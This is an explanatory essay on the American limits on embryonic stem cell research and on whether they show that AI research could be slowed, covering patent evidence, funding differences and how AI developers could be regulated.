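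The administration has thus limited which lines can become eligible, but the January notice did not cut funding for research on approved lines. The administration's stated aim goes further than the pause, since Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill said in the accompanying press release that Americans "deserve better alternatives to human embryonic stem cells" (NIH, 2026).

NIH announced a separate, stricter rule on fetal tissue a day earlier. Seger (2026), in *Washington Update*, explains that from 22 January NIH money could no longer support research on fetal tissue from elective abortions, whether in NIH's own laboratories or elsewhere. The rule does not cover hESCs, which do not come from fetuses, but in the same announcement NIH also said it would soon ask whether newer methods could replace hESCs.

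Like Bush's rule, the pause keeps newly derived lines out of federally funded research, but it should do much less harm. Federal grantees under Bush could obtain only about 21 lines and at first had no iPS cells as an alternative. By 2026, grantees had hundreds of lines, and nobody had added a new one for two years. NIH also reported that its support for hESC research had levelled off since 2019 while its support for iPS research kept growing.

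The International Society for Stem Cell Research still objected. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*, it argued that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", because federal money already could not pay for derivation. This is a strong argument against restricting existing lines, but it is weaker against a freeze on new lines, which removes one reason to derive them, as Bush intended in 2001. NIH, however, justified the pause by falling demand and better alternatives, and did not repeat Bush's argument about complicity.

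### Treatments from embryonic stem cells

Geron began the first trial of an hESC-derived treatment in October 2010 by injecting cells into a patient with a spinal cord injury. The company stopped the trial a year later to save money, and other companies took over the treatment. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any hESC-derived treatment, but trials in diabetes and Parkinson's disease had produced encouraging results.

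In June 2025 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published results for zimislecel, a treatment from Vertex Pharmaceuticals that supplies insulin-producing cells to people with severe type 1 diabetes. Of the 12 people who received a full dose, 10 no longer needed insulin a year later. Patients have to take drugs that suppress the immune system. Two of the 14 people in the trial died, one from a fungal meningitis that mostly affects people with weakened immunity.

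The Parkinson's treatment bemdaneprocel, from BlueRock Therapeutics, replaces lost dopamine-producing neurons. In a first trial of 12 patients, the transplanted cells survived and caused no serious side effects. Movement improved more in patients who received the higher dose, but the trial had no control group. BlueRock began a larger trial in 2025 that compares the treatment with sham surgery.

Several treatments that reached trials came from lines that the 2001 rule excluded from federal money:

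| Treatment | Condition | Cell line | Eligible under the 2001 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geron's nerve-support cells | Spinal cord injury | H1, Wisconsin | Yes |
| Bemdaneprocel | Parkinson's disease | H9, Wisconsin | Yes |
| STEM-PD | Parkinson's disease | RC17, Scotland | No |
| Advanced Cell Technology's retinal cells | Macular disease | MA09, Massachusetts | No |
| OpRegen | Macular degeneration | HAD-C 102, Israel | No |
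| ViaCyte's pancreatic cells | Type 1 diabetes | CyT49, California | No |

Research on excluded lines also contributed to zimislecel, which grew out of Douglas Melton's work at Harvard. His group used HUES8, one of the lines he had derived with private money, to develop a way to make insulin-producing cells.

Companies and foreign laboratories could develop these lines without NIH money, so the rule did not keep them out of medicine. The FDA also allowed trials of treatments made from both Wisconsin lines, which were eligible, although some critics had feared that the eligible lines would be useless for treatment because scientists had first grown them on mouse cells. The list does not show whether any of the treatments would have arrived sooner if American university laboratories could have used federal grants on every line from the start.

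## What the case is used to show about slowing AI research

A common objection to slowing AI research is that it can't be done, because someone will always build a technology that valuable. One way to test this claim is to look for valuable technologies that people have held back for ethical or safety reasons. If any exist, value alone does not guarantee that a technology will advance at full speed.

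The best-known lists of past limits on research leave out the American stem cell restriction, though it seems like an obvious example. The few people who raise it in debates about AI disagree about what it shows.

### The argument from past restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that restraint is common. She lists about ten areas where she guesses that concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed progress, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and much of medical research. For example, she writes that from the 1970s to the 2000s the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

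Grace argues that slowing AI can be worthwhile even if the delay is temporary. She also counts moving money and effort from dangerous work to other work as a way of slowing AI. On this view, a rule like Bush's could matter even if it only steered researchers towards older cell lines for a few years.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects case studies to give the argument better evidence. It defines a resisted technological temptation as a case where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect the actor. A company that drops a drug for fear of lawsuits would not count, because it is protecting itself. AI Impacts wants to know when ethical concerns, or risks to other people, can outweigh a large incentive.

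The project has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But much of that value would go to the public, and no single company or government could collect it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

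One good example is enough to refute the claim that valuable technologies always advance at full speed, but it is weak evidence about the odds of slowing AI. AI Impacts looks for cases where restraint worked, so its collection cannot show how often restraint fails. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people usually underestimate how often restraint works, because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and mostly forget the technologies that nobody built.

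### What the lists contain

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last changed in October 2023, lists the three investigated cases and eleven others that AI Impacts considers plausible. Embryonic stem cells are not among them, and the nearest entry is the genetic engineering of humans. Grace does not name embryonic stem cells either, and her nearest entries are human cloning and the genetic manipulation of humans. These are not close matches. Laws and professional norms in many countries discourage scientists from cloning or genetically altering humans at all, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies, whereas the 2001 rule only decided what the federal government would pay for.

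Maas's much longer list has about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned. The examples in *Paths Untaken* range from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet internet, but do not include stem cell research. His literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) does cite the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, as a success for voluntary rules.

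Newer discussions use much the same examples. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and an online supplement to it, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, cites rules on nuclear power, new drugs, housing and hairdressing. The Clearer Thinking podcast's interview with Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and heritable gene editing as precedents.

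A post on the political website Daily Kos cites the "chilling effect" of the stem cell limits as proof that restricting research can work, but the post is about devices that connect to the brain.

### Whether the restriction fits the definition

The federal government, as a funder, fits AI Impacts' definition fairly well. The White House expected the research to be valuable, but refused to pay for work on new stem cell lines because of harm to embryos rather than to itself. The government resisted only part of the temptation, though, because it also funded hESC research for the first time.

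American stem cell research as a whole is not an example of a lasting slowdown. Companies, donors and states kept paying for work on new stem cell lines, and by the end of the 2000s American laboratories were publishing at about the expected rate.

Germany is a better example from stem cell research. It banned the derivation of embryonic stem cells altogether, and countries with restrictive rules like Germany's produced well below their usual share of research. AI Impacts already lists genetically modified crops and fracking as technologies that "some countries" resisted, and could list embryonic stem cells the same way.

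### California as a warning

In a 2022 online discussion of AI policy, a sceptic used the stem cell case to argue that restrictions fail. The sceptic said that if the United States set up an office to inspect AI companies and enforce a ban on dangerous AI, Britain might have to do the same to see inside Google DeepMind, and companies might move to Canada if Canada refused to set up its own. The sceptic compared this with stem cells, where the federal government stopped funding the research for moral reasons and California funded it instead.

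That account leaves out that NIH never stopped funding hESC research on eligible lines, and that California took years to replace the money NIH withheld.

The comparison also fits a funding cut better than a ban. California could replace federal grants because the research was legal. If Congress banned a kind of AI research, a state could not make it legal by funding it. Research could still move abroad, and the stem cell case gives the sceptic some support on this point, because countries such as Britain and Singapore welcomed the work.

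Another participant replied that AI might be easier to control than most industries. If building human-level AI costs more than $1 billion and requires an unusual company culture, fewer than 20 firms in the Western world might be able to attempt it. A regulator could monitor that many, and the firms would have reason to report rivals who broke the rules. The sceptic partly agreed, and thought a limit on computing power would be more workable than a rule that tried to define dangerous research. But such a limit would fail if developers found a method that needed less computing power, pooled many small computers, or worked in secret for a government.

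The cost of frontier projects, which build the most capable systems, has since risen far above $1 billion. This strengthens the reply, but it also means that the firms under inspection are among the richest in the world and can afford to fight the rules.

### Regulation without global policing

Jeffrey Heninger, who researched AI Impacts' three cases, addresses the fear that work will move abroad. His *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, argues that heavy regulation has held back single industries while the rest of society carried on as before. He is replying to some critics of a long pause in AI research, who think that only a worldwide police state could enforce one.

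Heninger's main example is nuclear power. American safety rules made new plants uneconomic from the late 1970s, and he thinks this slowed reactor research worldwide, since countries that still build plants use designs developed before 1970. He argues that this happened because most innovation in an industry clusters in one or a few cities, which need skilled people, capital and a reliable legal system. If regulation destroys such a cluster, another country usually cannot rebuild it. Copying an existing technology is much easier, so regulation is more effective at slowing a technology before it is invented than after.

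The stem cell case is a poor test of this explanation because the 2001 rule did not destroy the American cluster. The leading universities found other money and recovered within a few years. The rule also came after the invention, when laboratories in several countries already had stem cell lines, so by Heninger's reasoning, one country's restriction would do little to stop the field.

Heninger accepts that AI poses some special problems, because people can do the research remotely and send a finished system anywhere as software. But he gives more weight to the hardware. Training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, and at several stages of the chip supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. Stem cell research had no comparable bottleneck once scientists could copy and ship the cell lines.

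### A student's estimate from patents

*Freeze! You Are Under a Ban* (FatStarfish, 2023), a student thesis written under a pen name, tries to measure whether the stem cell restriction worked. It begins with the March 2023 open letter in which more than a thousand technology figures called for a halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. FatStarfish asks whether governments can rein in a fast-moving field, and concludes that the restriction reduced hESC innovation.

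The thesis applies difference-in-differences to patents granted in the United States, with RNAi as the comparison field. The table shows how much the annual number of stem cell patents changed after 2001, relative to RNAi patents.

| Patents counted | Years of data | Estimated change per year | Statistically significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| hESC, US inventors | 1990–2005 | +48 | No |
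| hESC, US inventors | 1990–2008 | −35 | No |
| hESC, US inventors | 1990–2014 | −130 | Yes |
| hESC, US inventors | 1990–2022 | −175 | Yes |
| hESC and iPS, US inventors | 1990–2022 | −57 | No |
| hESC, inventors worldwide | 1990–2022 | −344 | Yes |

A shortfall of 175 patents a year is large, since American hESC patents peaked at just over 300. But the pattern of the estimates makes it hard to attribute the shortfall to the restriction.

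The timing of the estimated fall in patents doesn't fit the restriction. Data that end before Obama lifted it in 2009 show no clear fall. Assuming the effect began a year later gives an estimate of −79 for that period, which is still only weak evidence. The thesis attributes the delay to the time it takes to turn research into an approved patent. A lag of several years is plausible, but publications dipped early and then recovered. If patents followed publications, they should have dipped and recovered a few years later. Instead, the estimated shortfall in patents keeps growing long after 2009.

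iPS cells probably explain much of the late drop. The search for hESC patents left out any patent that mentioned iPS cells. After 2007, an inventor who worked with embryonic stem cells had good reason to mention iPS cells as an alternative, and one such mention would remove the patent from the count. When the author includes iPS patents, the shortfall shrinks by two-thirds.

The worldwide figure is the strongest evidence against the thesis's conclusion. It includes American patents, and subtracting them leaves a shortfall of about 169 a year among patents with no American inventor. That is almost as large as the American shortfall, although NIH's rule did not apply to foreign scientists. If research had moved abroad, foreign patents should have done better than American ones. The thesis suggests that the restriction may have disrupted international collaboration, but Vakili and colleagues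 found that American hESC scientists worked with foreign colleagues unusually often. A simpler explanation is that RNAi patents grew faster than hESC patents in most places, for reasons unrelated to American funding.

### How AI research differs

Even a precise estimate for stem cells would be hard to apply to AI, because the two fields differ in most of the ways that affect whether a restriction works.

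| | hESC research under the 2001 rule | Frontier AI research in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Federal and private money in roughly equal parts, then states | Mostly private companies |
| Visibility of the restricted act | Each federal grant application had to name a cell line | Large data centres are easy to find, but their use is harder to check |
| Substitutes | Older lines, adult stem cells and later iPS cells | Narrower AI systems, or other methods of building equally capable ones |
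| Cost | Within reach of a university with private donors | Billions of dollars |
| Commercial pressure | Weak, with treatments many years from sale | Strong, with products already on sale |
| Motive for restriction | Avoiding complicity in the destruction of embryos | Mainly preventing harm from the finished systems |

The difference in funding matters most for a rule like Bush's. A pause in federal grants would do little to slow AI, because companies do most of the leading research. In its review of the three cases, AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at about $100 billion and noted that Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. That investment was more than three times what California authorised for ten years of stem cell research, and companies have spent far more on AI since.

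A funder can sometimes influence work it does not pay for. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which can make viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. Laboratories that continued with other money put their future federal grants at risk. That threat works on universities, but it would have little effect on an AI company funded by investment and sales.

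A government would probably need binding rules to restrain companies, and those require inspectors who can recognise a violation. AI Impacts observes that a nuclear plant is obvious early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine. NIH had a much easier task because it could check a grant application against a list of approved cell lines.

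Commercial pressure also makes restraint harder. In *Paths Untaken*, Maas lists features that seem to have helped restrain earlier technologies, including a long and uncertain path to a useful product, with nothing profitable to sell along the way. hESC research had this feature, whereas AI companies can sell each new model. Maas also thought in 2022 that AI lacked the public aversion that had helped stop other technologies. Public concern about AI has grown since then, so this difference may now be smaller.

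Substitutes matter differently in the two cases because the objections differ. Opponents of hESC research objected to how scientists obtained the cells, so iPS cells gave them what they wanted even if the science advanced just as fast. People who fear advanced AI mostly object to what the finished system might do. A new training method that avoided a limit on computing power but produced an equally dangerous system would defeat the limit's purpose. Narrower systems are a better substitute, and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow medical AI to continue under supervision.

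The motive for a restriction also affects how many gaps it can have and still achieve its purpose. Bush could keep federal money from supporting the destruction of embryos whatever other funders did. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even rules as strict as those on nuclear power would not be enough if one developer escaped them.
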